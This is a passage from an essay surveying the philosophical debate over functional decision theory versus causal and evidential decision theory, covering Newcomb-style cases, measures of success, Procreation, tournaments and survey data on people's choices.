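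Each decision problem in that paper comes with a "dependence function", so the paper doesn't settle when a prediction depends on a choice. This function takes the agent's policy and returns the policies of her predictors or of agents similar to her. If it returns her own policy unchanged, the other party is in effect her copy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* similarly assumes that a perfect predictor forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it. An agent can use models like these to work out what follows from a given dependence, but not to determine whether a prediction based on nationality or an appointment book depends on her choice.

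### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

MacAskill argues that even if the predictor runs a simulation, there isn't always a fact about whether it runs the agent's algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign when an ordinary calculator wouldn't and omits it when an ordinary calculator would show it. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator works out a sum and then reverses its sign. If a number with a minus sign is positive in that country, the two calculators run the same algorithm but display the results differently. MacAskill thinks that there are only two physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how people interpret it. FDT would then recommend one-boxing on one interpretation of the predictor's simulation and two-boxing on another.

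One reader answered that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether the two algorithms are really the same. If her output is "two-box" and the simulation's is "deux boîtes", she can compare that pair with "one-box" and "une boîte". This reply deals with the example, because FDT depends on whether the outputs would differ together. If the ordinary calculator gave a different answer, the foreign one would too, whatever its minus sign means.

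But MacAskill has a harder version of the problem. On most accounts, a physical process carries out a computation as long as there is some mapping from its physical states to computational ones, and there are usually many such mappings. Part of the US economy might be isomorphic to FDT's algorithm. If so, an agent who supposed that her procedure's output was different would also have to suppose that the economy was different, and this might affect which act looked better. Pointing out an isomorphism doesn't solve this problem, because there are too many isomorphisms.

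Demski agrees that a satisfactory account of computation must not have this result, and regards the problem as one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. But he thinks he needs facts about computation anyway, because he believes that whether an organism is suffering depends on what computations take place in it. He also points out that Bayesians already accept that a problem doesn't fix a unique set of probabilities. An agent's view of what depends on her algorithm might be subjective in a similar way, although he would prefer not to add to the indeterminacy. The appeal to suffering won't persuade anyone who rejects a computational view of the mind. However, Neal's defence of CDT relies on a similar view, since the agent can be unsure whether she is the simulation only if running the right process is enough to produce a mind like hers. A critic of FDT who uses that defence can't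 also claim that which process a system runs is just a matter of interpretation.

### Supposing the impossible

A follower of FDT also has to suppose that a fixed function gives an output it doesn't give. Schwarz knows of no good models for supposing something impossible, and he gives three more specific reasons for concern.

In proofs by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommended two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box was empty and that it held a million dollars. MacAskill has a related worry. When he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines radically different laws of nature and no atoms or electrons, which isn't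 what Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to consider.

Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities remain coherent under such a supposition. The agent is presumably still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. She would then be certain of the axioms while giving zero probability to one of their consequences, which violates the rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim they can adapt a theorem by Joyce that derives expected utility maximization from simpler rules about preference, but Joyce assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent under a supposition.

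Finally, a supposition about a function isn't limited to a particular time and place, and Schwarz asks how much else the agent should hold fixed. Suppose FDT recommends one act in one problem and another act in a different kind of problem. If imagining a different output for the first problem also changes the output for the second, FDT might recommend an act only because a different act has benefits in the other problem. The same question arises with the predictor who relies on past choices. If the agent holds her earlier outputs fixed, his prediction doesn't depend on today's choice, and she should take both boxes.

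Demski thinks these difficulties would be damning if some other approach could avoid them. He partly answers the worry about coherence with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It keeps many of the virtues of ordinary probability without requiring an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows. So far, though, it has produced only a conditional probability that takes logical uncertainty into account. This is closer in spirit to EDT than to FDT, although it gives the same answers as FDT in some problems.

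Demski also borrows an argument from Yudkowsky's earlier work on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. CDT takes the causal structure of a problem as given and doesn't explain how the agent learned it, so it is incomplete in the same way as FDT. Demski grants that many people will find it more plausible that an agent can learn about causes than about subjunctive dependence, but he isn't certain that causes are easier to learn about. A robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to discover that the two run on separate computers and don't affect each other. This is a good point about how things would look to the robot, but people can test whether two computers affect each other, and nobody has a comparable test for subjunctive dependence.

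Demski originally went further and argued that followers of CDT must also reason about impossible mathematics, because physics is mathematics. A commenter replied that one can describe a physical system by equations and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed, without supposing that any mathematical truth is false. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

He can point to small models in which the suppositions are precise. In modal UDT, the agent is a program that reasons about its own output using the logic of what can be proved. Roughly, it treats an output as possible unless it can prove that it won't give that output. Its output is fixed, but because it can't prove in advance what that output will be, it can compare several possible outcomes without running into a contradiction. This avoids the round square in the problems the model covers, because the agent never supposes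 anything it can already refute.

However, Demski admits that theories like FDT fail in these models when the agent can simulate the predictor. Suppose the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction. The prediction is then a known fact, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever it was, so the agent takes both. A predictor who can reason well enough to foresee this leaves the opaque box empty. Demski concludes that FDT, as these models represent it, two-boxes more often than he would like. He thinks a better account of logical suppositions must avoid this result, but he doesn't see the result as a reason to abandon the project. But simple predictors are the easiest to simulate, so the models fail in the cases where a better account of dependence would help most in answering MacAskill.

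Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares need an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. Such agents could exist, whether or not they follow FDT, so the supposition involves no contradiction. She would still have to decide what else would be different if she were that kind of agent. The predictor's prediction would probably be different if he scanned her brain, but probably not if he only asked whether she was Scottish.

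## What it means for a decision theory to do better

Defenders of FDT often answer a counterexample by arguing that agents who follow FDT end up with more utility than agents who follow other theories, whatever one thinks of taking Left in Bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case mainly on this argument, and write that "Utility has primacy".

One of their examples is Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, which would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver who detects lies with 99 percent accuracy will take her to the city only if convinced that she will pay $1,000 on arrival. A follower of CDT or EDT knows she would see no reason to pay once she arrived, so she can't honestly promise to, and she loses $990,000 on average. A follower of FDT would pay. She loses $10,990 on average, mostly because the driver mistakes her for a liar one time in a hundred.

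These averages include the agents who die in the desert. Among those who reach the city, the ones who refuse to pay are $1,000 better off.

### Whom to count

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for switching between several measures of success. Sometimes they compare how much utility the followers of each theory get over their lives. Elsewhere they compare averages for agents who face the same dilemma repeatedly, or ask who does better "in expectation" without saying when to calculate the expectation. They also claim that FDT does best in fair problems.

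Which decision theory does better in the transparent-box problem depends heavily on the choice of measure. The table lists the averages for Drescher's version by what the agent sees.

| | Sees both boxes full | Sees the second box empty | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of FDT | $1,000,000 (99% of cases) | $1,000 (1% of cases) | $990,010 |
| Follower of CDT | $1,001,000 (1% of cases) | $1,000 (99% of cases) | $11,000 |

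Whatever the agent sees, a follower of CDT does at least as well as a follower of FDT, but followers of CDT get far less on average. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a version in which followers of FDT leave the $1,000 behind even when the second box is empty, so followers of CDT do better whatever they see.

Hospital statistics can show the same pattern. A hospital that admits the sickest patients may have better results than its rival with both mild and severe cases, and still lose a larger share of its patients overall. Most people would then compare the hospitals on similar patients, and critics of FDT want to compare the theories the same way. A defender can answer that the hospital didn't make its patients sicker before they arrived, whereas followers of CDT usually find the second box empty because they would take both.

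Repeating the dilemma doesn't settle which theory does better, because the result depends on where each repetition starts. If each repetition includes a new prediction, followers of FDT win easily. If each begins with an agent looking at two full boxes, followers of CDT win by $1,000 every time. Comparing expected utility has the same problem, since it is higher for FDT when calculated before the prediction and higher for CDT when calculated after the agent has seen the million.

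Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a somewhat more adequate test is which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that test, selfish followers of CDT generally do better. He adds that he can't prove his test is more adequate.

### Success over a lifetime

MacAskill finds that the paper most often compares decision theories by utility over a lifetime. He objects that this evaluates decision procedures, while CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She would do better by following rules such as not bringing out her queen too early. So even if FDT were the best procedure to follow, it might not be the correct standard for acts.

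MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best decision procedure. He argues that people can't carry out the calculations any of these theories requires, so they do better with rough rules. Demski thinks this objection is weaker if one evaluates only an algorithm's output on a given input.

Which procedure is best also depends on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she adopted the "correct" theory and did worse. MacAskill answers that his hopes would depend on what she would face and what he knew about it. He would hope that she follows EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, but CDT if he knew that she didn't have the gene. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would prefer that she follow any other theory.

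His first answer shows that the daughter test isn't neutral. Following EDT wouldn't protect her from the gene, but if EDT leads her not to smoke, that is good news, since it suggests she doesn't have the gene. A parent who asks which theory it would be best to hear that she follows is judging theories the way a follower of EDT judges acts.

Schwarz objects that an agent's success over a lifetime also depends on what it cares about. If he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care about other people. A prisoner who values her twin's payoff as much as her own will cooperate whatever she expects the twin to do. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such agents would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises.

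James, the reader who had questioned the blackmail case, objected that changing an agent's goals abandons the distinction between goals and strategies, which leaves no standard for comparing decision theories. James compared thought experiments to unit tests, the small checks programmers run on their code, and claimed that only FDT passes them all. Schwarz replied that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post. James is right that comparing proud followers of CDT with selfish followers of FDT tests their goals as well as their theories. But Schwarz's point weakens one kind of evidence for FDT, because if people who refuse to pay blackmailers do well in life, pride may explain it.

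### Procreation

Schwarz also constructed a case in which following FDT seems to make an agent's life worse with no compensating benefit. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose that never existing is worth 0 to him, a miserable life 80 and a happy life 100. Let p be his probability that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the man follows FDT, he supposes that his father's output would change with his own. The output "no children" is then worth 100(1 − p) on average, because he was never born with probability p and is happy otherwise. If the output is "children", he exists and is miserable, which is worth 80. FDT therefore recommends having children whenever p is above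 0.2.

A follower of CDT with the same kind of father reasons that he already exists, so he has no children and gets 100. The follower of FDT gives up 20 for the sake of an existence he already has. In the transparent boxes, an agent's own disposition usually explains why she sees a million, but here the man owes his existence to his father's disposition. Schwarz wrote in 2019 that he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in this case.

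One reader replied that the case is impossible. If the father faced the same choice, he had the same reason to believe that his own father had faced it, and so on back through the generations. The chain must start with somebody whose existence didn't depend on such a choice, so he would have had no children and the later generations wouldn't exist. James similarly objected that the father can't have had the same reason to procreate as the son.

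Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. This rescues the case. If one ancestor held that belief mistakenly, followed FDT and had children, then his son has a father who really did face the same choice, and so does every later descendant who follows FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim only for agents with accurate beliefs, which excludes the first ancestor but not the others.

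Another reader objected in 2022 that the two sons don't face the same problem. A follower of CDT can have no children and live happily, but a follower of FDT who made that choice would never have been born. Heighn makes the same objection and proposes a revised case, Procreation*, in which the father followed whatever theory the son follows. A follower of FDT still has children and gets 80. A follower of CDT would have no children, so he would not exist if his father had faced the same choice. If p is now the probability that the father faced that choice, followers of CDT average 100(1 − p), so FDT does better whenever p is above 0.2.

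That average includes sons who were never born. Any follower of CDT who faces the choice in Procreation* gets 100, while any follower of FDT who faces it gets 80. The comparison therefore depends on whom one counts, as it does with the transparent boxes. Heighn also imagines a follower of FDT whose father followed CDT, and concludes that this son has no children and lives happily. But a father who followed CDT and faced the same choice would have had no children, so that son wouldn't exist either.

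Procreation* gives followers of each theory equally unhelpful fathers, which is a reasonable way to make the comparison more even. But a defender of FDT still has to answer the original case by explaining why a man whose father followed FDT should be miserable when another man with the same kind of father needn't be.

### Newcomb's Revenge and fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory can do best in every possible setting. They mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to agents only if she predicts that they would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and set this case aside because it punishes agents for what they would do in a different problem. They claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the problem at hand. They report that they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which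 FDT loses.

Schwarz based an objection on Newcomb's Revenge, a case where $1 million goes to agents who would two-box in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge, since their choice there doesn't affect the prediction. So an agent who would one-box in the original problem gets $1,000, and one who would two-box gets $1,001,000.

Schwarz argues that the Revenge is no less fair than Newcomb's original problem. In the original, a demon gives a million to agents disposed to one-box, and in the Revenge, a demon gives a million to agents disposed to two-box. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness distinguishes the two problems, because the first demon rewards agents for what they will do with the boxes in front of them, and the second rewards them for what they would do with other boxes. But a follower of CDT finds the Revenge no more unfair than the original,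 because by the time she chooses, her act can't affect the million in either case.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz had already asked what "depends" means in the definition of a fair problem. If it refers to evidence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what an act would change, followers of CDT will insist that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the outcome also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but considers it tailored to FDT. The most serious difficulty with the definition seems to be that judging whether a problem is fair requires knowing what depends on a choice, and the theories disagree about what does.

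It is also unclear where one problem ends and another begins. Suppose that an agent will face either the original problem or the Revenge, that the demons never err, and that r is the probability of the Revenge. Her behavior in the original problem is now part of the single larger problem she faces. Being disposed to one-box there is worth

(1 − r) × $1,000,000 + r × $1,000,

while being disposed to two-box is worth

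(1 − r) × $1,000 + r × $1,001,000.

One-boxing is the better disposition only if r is below 999/1999, or just under one half.

One of Schwarz's readers argued that r is small, because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while demons who punish trustworthy people are rare. Schwarz replied that such everyday cases resemble Newcomb's problem only if people care about nothing but money or years in prison. Real people also care about their integrity, their reputation and each other. The reader may well be right about how often the two kinds of problem occur, but this is an empirical claim, and it would support one-boxing even if the Revenge were fair.

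Demski thinks the FDT paper "dropped the ball" by not defining fairness in a simple setting. He would measure success by the prior instead, and in a single-player game tree this requires no notion of fairness. That makes the claim that FDT does better precise, but critics reject evaluation by the prior, so the claim no longer gives them an independent reason to accept FDT.

The definition of fairness also counts as fair a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares consider unfair. Someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT in their examples, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on the agent's act, yet Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with that of Carl, who follows CDT, in a game where he must act differently from a copy of himself. They admit they have no general method for turning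 a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

### One defector among cooperators

Newcomb's Revenge requires a strange demon, but Dai found a case that requires only other agents. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* describes a population of mostly UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. When random pairs play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, the CDT agents do better than the UDT agents.

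Yudkowsky's Arbital article *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (2016) discusses a version with 99 followers of logical decision theory (LDT) and one follower of CDT. LDT is the family of theories that includes FDT and UDT. Each player plays every other player once. Two players who both cooperate get 2 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

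Each LDT agent faces 98 others who will do whatever she does, and one CDT agent who will defect. If she cooperates, she gets 98 × 2 = 196 points. If she defects, she gets 99. So the LDT agents cooperate. The CDT agent defects against all 99 and gets 99 × 3 = 297.

A reader of the article couldn't see how LDT was losing, since an LDT agent gets more by cooperating than she would by defecting. That is correct, but it compares her payoff with what she would have got by defecting, not with what the CDT agent gets.

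Yudkowsky gives two replies. The first imagines an agent who follows LDT-Prime, an algorithm slightly different from LDT, so that her choices don't vary with the others'. She could also defect against everyone, and she would do better than the CDT agent in other Newcomb-like problems. So the advantage comes from being different, not from CDT in particular. This is a good point, but it raises a problem for LDT. If a slight difference is enough to make an agent's choices independent of the others', LDT agents can count on one another's cooperation only when their algorithms are almost identical, which would rarely be true outside a thought experiment.

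The second reply is that the tournament is unfair, because 98 opponents mirror an LDT agent and none mirror the CDT agent. The Arbital article illustrates this with a $20 bill lying in the street. Two days earlier, a predictor bombed an orphanage if LDT's output was to pick up the bill. An LDT agent leaves the bill there. A CDT agent picks it up and criticizes the LDT agent for refusing $20 that was available to anyone. By CDT's standards both agents had the same opportunity, but by LDT's standards only the CDT agent could take the money without an orphanage having been bombed.

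The reader who defended LDT's score proposed a test that favors CDT, although it sounds neutral. It keeps the other players fixed, puts each agent in turn into the same empty place, and compares the scores. With 100 LDT agents and one CDT agent as the other players, an LDT agent would get 200 points and a CDT agent 301. The test favors CDT because it keeps the opponents' algorithms fixed but doesn't account for the link between the LDT candidate's choice and the choices of the other LDT agents.

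Yudkowsky concedes that the orphanage case seems to refute, at least technically, the general claim that LDT does well in a strictly larger class of fair problems than CDT. He also grants that the tournament seems in some sense natural or realistic. The case limits Demski's argument that followers of CDT would often choose to adopt FDT. A CDT agent whom nobody can identify in a population of cooperators has no reason to do so, since she would lose about a third of her points by adopting LDT.

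The result reverses if everybody follows the same theory. Each agent gets 198 points in a population of 100 LDT agents, but 99 in a population of 100 CDT agents. A single agent therefore does better by following CDT when the rest follow LDT, but everyone does better if they all follow LDT than if they all follow CDT.

### Imposing a theory on a whole population

Sjölander proposes a measure of this second kind, based on an imagined policy-maker who could use education or regulation to make a whole population follow one decision theory, and who wants average utility to be as high as possible. In Sjölander's structural equations, a variable D represents the theory that each agent follows. To evaluate a theory d, one sets D to d for everybody, uses the equations to work out what happens, and takes the average utility, E(U(d)).

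In this model, followers of CDT and EDT choose acts based on population averages. Sjölander adds a third theory, personal decision theory (PDT), under which each agent chooses the act that would be best for her in particular.

Sjölander then proves three results. The first is that if agents have correct models of whatever their theory requires them to know, CDT and EDT each prescribe a single act to everyone. The other two results also assume that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose. Under both assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that prescribes a single act to everyone, including EDT, and PDT does at least as well as any theory.

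The smoking lesion satisfies the second assumption, because an agent's decision theory affects her health and enjoyment only by affecting whether she smokes. Suppose smoking would be better for 70 percent of people and abstaining for 30 percent, and each person's utility is 1 if she does what is better for her and 0 otherwise. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke, and average utility would be 0.7. If everyone followed PDT, 70 percent would smoke, the rest would abstain, and the average would be 1.

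This result supports PDT less than it may seem to, because the first assumption requires that a follower of PDT know exactly how much utility she would get from each act, including whether smoking would give her cancer. If she knows this and takes the best option, no other act would have given her more utility. In effect, she is following MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs. Sjölander's proof therefore helps to locate the dispute about that principle, by showing that it is the best rule for a population of fully informed agents to follow, provided that following it affects them only through their acts.

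In Newcomb's problem that condition fails if the predictor can detect signs of which theory an agent follows. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to one-box, and that two theories prescribing the same act to everyone lead to the same predictions. PDT then recommends two-boxing and does exactly as well as CDT. Both do better than EDT if

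Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

If the predictor uses only traits that the agent's theory doesn't affect, such as her age, Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000.

In Newcomb's problem, a theory that randomizes may do better than one that always takes one box or one that always takes both. Suppose the probability that the predictor predicts two-boxing is the square of the probability that the person two-boxes. The best policy is then to two-box at random one time in 2,000, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

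Sjölander doesn't evaluate FDT, but the results cover any theory that has everyone choose the same act. FDT does as well as EDT if it recommends one-boxing and as well as CDT if it recommends two-boxing. Followers of FDT who knew Δ and treated it as the degree to which the prediction depends on their procedure would one-box only when Δ is above 0.001. FDT would then match the better of EDT and CDT for any predictor. This is probably the clearest sense in which FDT can do better in Newcomb's problem, although it replaces subjunctive dependence with a theory's ordinary causal influence on its followers.

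### Whether any measure is neutral

Sjölander wanted a measure that applies equally to every theory, however its followers reason. E(U(d)) treats the theories alike once the calculation is set up, but the theories disagree about some of the choices made in setting it up. One such choice is to have the policy-maker impose a theory before the predictor examines anyone. If she imposed it after the predictor had filled the boxes, Δ would be zero however accurate he was, and CDT would do better than EDT by $1,000. So the measure favors one-boxing only if the theory is imposed early enough to affect the prediction, and a two-boxer can object that an agent facing the boxes chooses after they have been filled.

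The measure also relies on an intervention, like CDT, but it intervenes on theories instead of acts. A follower of EDT might prefer to compare people who already follow each theory. Suppose the predictor relies only on education, and better-educated people more often follow EDT and more often find a million in the box. Followers of EDT would then be richer on average, although making others follow EDT wouldn't put a million in anyone's box.

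MacAskill argues that it begs the question to tell followers of CDT that FDT gets more expected utility in Newcomb's problem, because they already believe that two-boxing has the higher expected utility. Counting dollars avoids this disagreement, but one still has to decide which agents to count and whether to start counting before or after the prediction.

Some of these measures are clearly right for a particular purpose. For example, a designer releasing agents into a world of accurate predictors should calculate expected payoffs from a point before the predictions are made. Supporters of global CDT or binding can agree with this and still hold that an unbound agent who sees two full boxes should take both.

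## Whether intuitions about cases should settle the verdict

Since no measure of success is neutral, one might instead judge decision theories by whether their recommendations in particular cases look wrong. Critics do this when they object to what FDT recommends in Bomb. Defenders sometimes reply that intuitions are a poor guide, but they also appeal to intuitions, especially when they argue against CDT.

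### Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares base their argument in *Cheating Death in Damascus* on cases where they expect readers to agree. In Death on Olympus, Death tells an agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already chosen where to go by predicting where she will be. She can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death goes to the wrong place, she lives forever, which is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501.

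| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, the agent does worse on Olympus than in either city. A follower of CDT treats Death's location as fixed, so she never climbs Olympus. She dies in one of the cities and gets nothing, while followers of EDT and FDT climb and get $500. If Death is fallible but equally accurate about all three destinations, a follower of EDT should still climb whenever his accuracy is above about 67 percent.

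Levinstein and Soares consider this fatal to every standard version of CDT, but they don't count Newcomb's problem as decisive, because intuitions about it are so divided. They suggest that one-boxing should become the consensus if FDT does.

We can reasonably give more weight to clear cases, but people may disagree about which cases are clear. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because this pays more whatever they contain has the same reason not to climb Olympus. CDT looks worse in the Olympus case, because an agent who expects to go to Aleppo also expects Death to be there and wishes she were going to Damascus. But that doesn't make climbing any better by CDT's standards.

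Levinstein and Soares also offer no evidence that most people share their verdicts. They find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse to buy the coin in Ahmed's variant of Death in Damascus. But Schwarz, who is such a defender, says most followers of CDT would not agree that the theory gets that case wrong.

Levinstein and Soares expect some readers to be tempted to pay in XOR Blackmail, and hope that the temptation will fade once they have read FDT's analysis. It is fine to revise an intuition in response to an argument, but a critic can equally hope that the attraction of climbing Olympus will fade once readers have understood CDT.

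### Principles, theorems and success

Instead of judging by cases, one can argue from general principles, such as Guaranteed Payoffs. But philosophers disagree about principles too. *Newcomb's Problem*, which reviews a collection of essays for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes one by Andreou on whether an agent may ever rationally choose an option she knows for certain to be the worst available.

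Neal also discusses the sure-thing principle, which Shafir and Tversky use to defend two-boxing. Under this principle, an agent who would prefer one act to another in every possible state of the world should also prefer it when she doesn't know which state is actual. The principle applies only when the states are independent of the acts, though it sounds undeniable without that restriction. For example, a student might reason that she will either pass or fail her exam, and that either way she would rather not have studied. This reasoning fails because studying affects whether she passes. The rival theories differ on what counts as independent.

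Schwarz points out that representation theorems also support the standard theories. A representation theorem starts from rules for rational preference, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. It shows that anyone who obeys all the rules chooses as if she had probabilities and utilities and maximized expected utility. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject at least one of the rules.

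Joyce proved such a theorem for CDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they can easily adapt it to FDT. One obstacle is Schwarz's doubt that probabilities stay coherent under an impossible supposition. Another is the theorem's assumption that an agent does perform an act on the supposition that she performs it. FDT violates this assumption in Schwarz's blackmail case, because if FDT recommended refusing, the victim would probably have received no demand to refuse.

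A defender might avoid the second problem by ranking policies instead of acts, since the victim can have a policy of refusing even if nobody ever blackmails her. The problem of coherence would remain, and a theorem about policies would show only how to rank them. A critic could still deny that an agent who sees a bomb should follow the best policy.

Schwarz considers a representation theorem optional, and EDT has one too, so a theorem can't show by itself which theory is correct. People accept the rules behind these theorems because they find them plausible, and that is an intuition too, though about abstract rules rather than cases. Vivid details are less likely to distort such intuitions, but it is also easier to accept an abstract rule without noticing its implications.

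Judging decision theories by their success doesn't avoid relying on intuitions either. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Preston Greene proposes a "success-first" approach, which judges theories by how effectively they bring about what ultimately matters under idealized conditions. The reviewer notes that applying this approach to dispositions leads to a theory that recommends one-boxing even when the boxes are transparent. It would favor two-boxing if applied to the act of someone who already sees the million. So one first has to decide whether to judge dispositions or acts, and people rely on intuitions to make that choice.

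### Neal's series of cases

Neal tries to make intuitions more reliable instead of replacing them. Neal thinks 57 years of debate have failed to produce agreement because people discuss Newcomb's problem too abstractly for common sense to help much. Nozick had already warned that repeating one of the arguments "loudly and slowly" was no use. So Neal starts with a judgment that everyone accepts about a realistic case and extends it towards Newcomb's problem through a series of four cases.

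Neal argues from four cases. The first is the usual smoking lesion. In the second, the lesion affects people's decision rules instead of their desires. In the third, the impersonal Newcomb problem, many unknown influences on a whole population replace the lesion. The fourth is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who relies on statistics about categories of people. In all four, the better act is evidence of something bad only because the two have a common cause. Neal argues that this is no reason to avoid the act in the first case, and therefore not in the others.

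Neal also considers two well-known arguments, the one-boxers' "Why ain'cha rich?" and the two-boxers' "You could have done better." The one-boxers' argument has an easy answer in the smoking case, since a smoker with cancer can say that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. It fails completely in the impersonal case, because two-boxers always leave with more than the one-boxers from the same population.

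A follower of FDT can accept most of this, since she smokes in the first two cases and usually takes both boxes in the other two. A follower of EDT is more likely to object to the second case, as Ahmed does when he argues that a lesion could not work that way. The series is therefore mainly an argument against EDT.

A defender of FDT would object if Neal moved from a predictor who uses statistics to one who works out what her decision procedure will output. That output then connects her choice to the prediction, and FDT treats it very differently from a lesion. Agreeing about the smoking case doesn't help decide whether that difference matters.

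A defender could also build a series of cases in the opposite direction. In the first, an agent can bind herself to one-box before a predictor examines her, and everyone agrees that she should. In the second, she can't bind herself but can form an intention before he examines her. In the third, he has already examined her. In the fourth, the boxes are also transparent, and in the fifth, one of them contains a bomb. Followers of CDT object at the third case, and followers of EDT object at the fourth. So a judgment about one case doesn't extend to the next just because the change between them is small. One must also judge that the change makes no relevant difference. But a series can show at which step two people begin to disagree.

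### What people choose

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* includes 1,071 philosophers' answers to a question about Newcomb's problem in 2020. Of these philosophers, 39 percent accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31 percent favored one box, and 31 percent gave another answer (they could choose more than one). Among the 48 decision theorists in the main sample, 73 percent favored two boxes and 21 percent favored one, according to *2020 philpapers survey results*, a breakdown of the data.

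The specialists may favor two boxes because they understand the arguments better, because they learned decision theory from supporters of CDT, or because they already found CDT attractive when they entered the field. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations. The survey also had no question about FDT, and a vote for one box could come from a follower of EDT or FDT.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews how people choose in Newcomb's problem and adds two new experiments. In 1974, 652 readers of *Scientific American* sent in their answers after reading arguments for both sides. MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) ran the first controlled study, and Shafir and Tversky invented a predicting program to make it clearer that the choice couldn't affect the prediction.

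| Participants | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89% | 11% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| First new experiment | 99 | 85% | 15% |
| Second new experiment | 92 | 34% | 66% |

In the new experiments, participants imagined a game show where they could take or refuse $1,000. A machine had already transferred $1,000,000 to their bank account if it had predicted that they would refuse. The second experiment differed from the first in three ways. The researchers added a sentence saying that the machine based its prediction on information it collected before the show. They asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so that participants also had to think about wrong predictions. They recruited people through a different website.

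The researchers suspect that people who one-box tacitly assume that such a strong correlation must be causal. They think the extra questions mattered most, because they drew attention to the fact that the money was already either there or not. That is plausible, but three things changed at once, so the experiments can't show which was responsible. Thinking about wrong predictions may also have made people more likely to two-box. Another limitation is that the researchers excluded about 71 percent of the original participants in each experiment for failing attention or comprehension checks or not following instructions.

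The researchers also asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning with no memory of their choice. Joyce thinks that two-boxing is the right choice, but that a two-boxer should hope to learn that she one-boxed, since she would then almost certainly be rich. However, 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment preferred to learn that they had two-boxed. They may have agreed with CDT about the act without having its usual rationale in mind.

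People who one-box don't necessarily reason like followers of EDT or FDT. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites Dilip Ninan's argument that anyone in Newcomb's problem should have at least a slight suspicion that her choice affects how much money is in the boxes. At the usual stakes, a follower of CDT should one-box if she thinks the chance of this is more than about one in a thousand. So the number of people who one-box is weak evidence about how many find FDT's reasoning attractive.

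No published survey appears to cover Bomb or Schwarz's blackmail case. Schwarz has said only that he would bet most people share his intuitions about blackmail, Procreation and the transparent boxes. He may be right, but the answers to Newcomb's problem varied so much that assuming a stable majority in any of these cases would be unwise. A useful survey of Bomb would vary the harm and the predictor's error rate separately.

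### Reasons for distrust and trust

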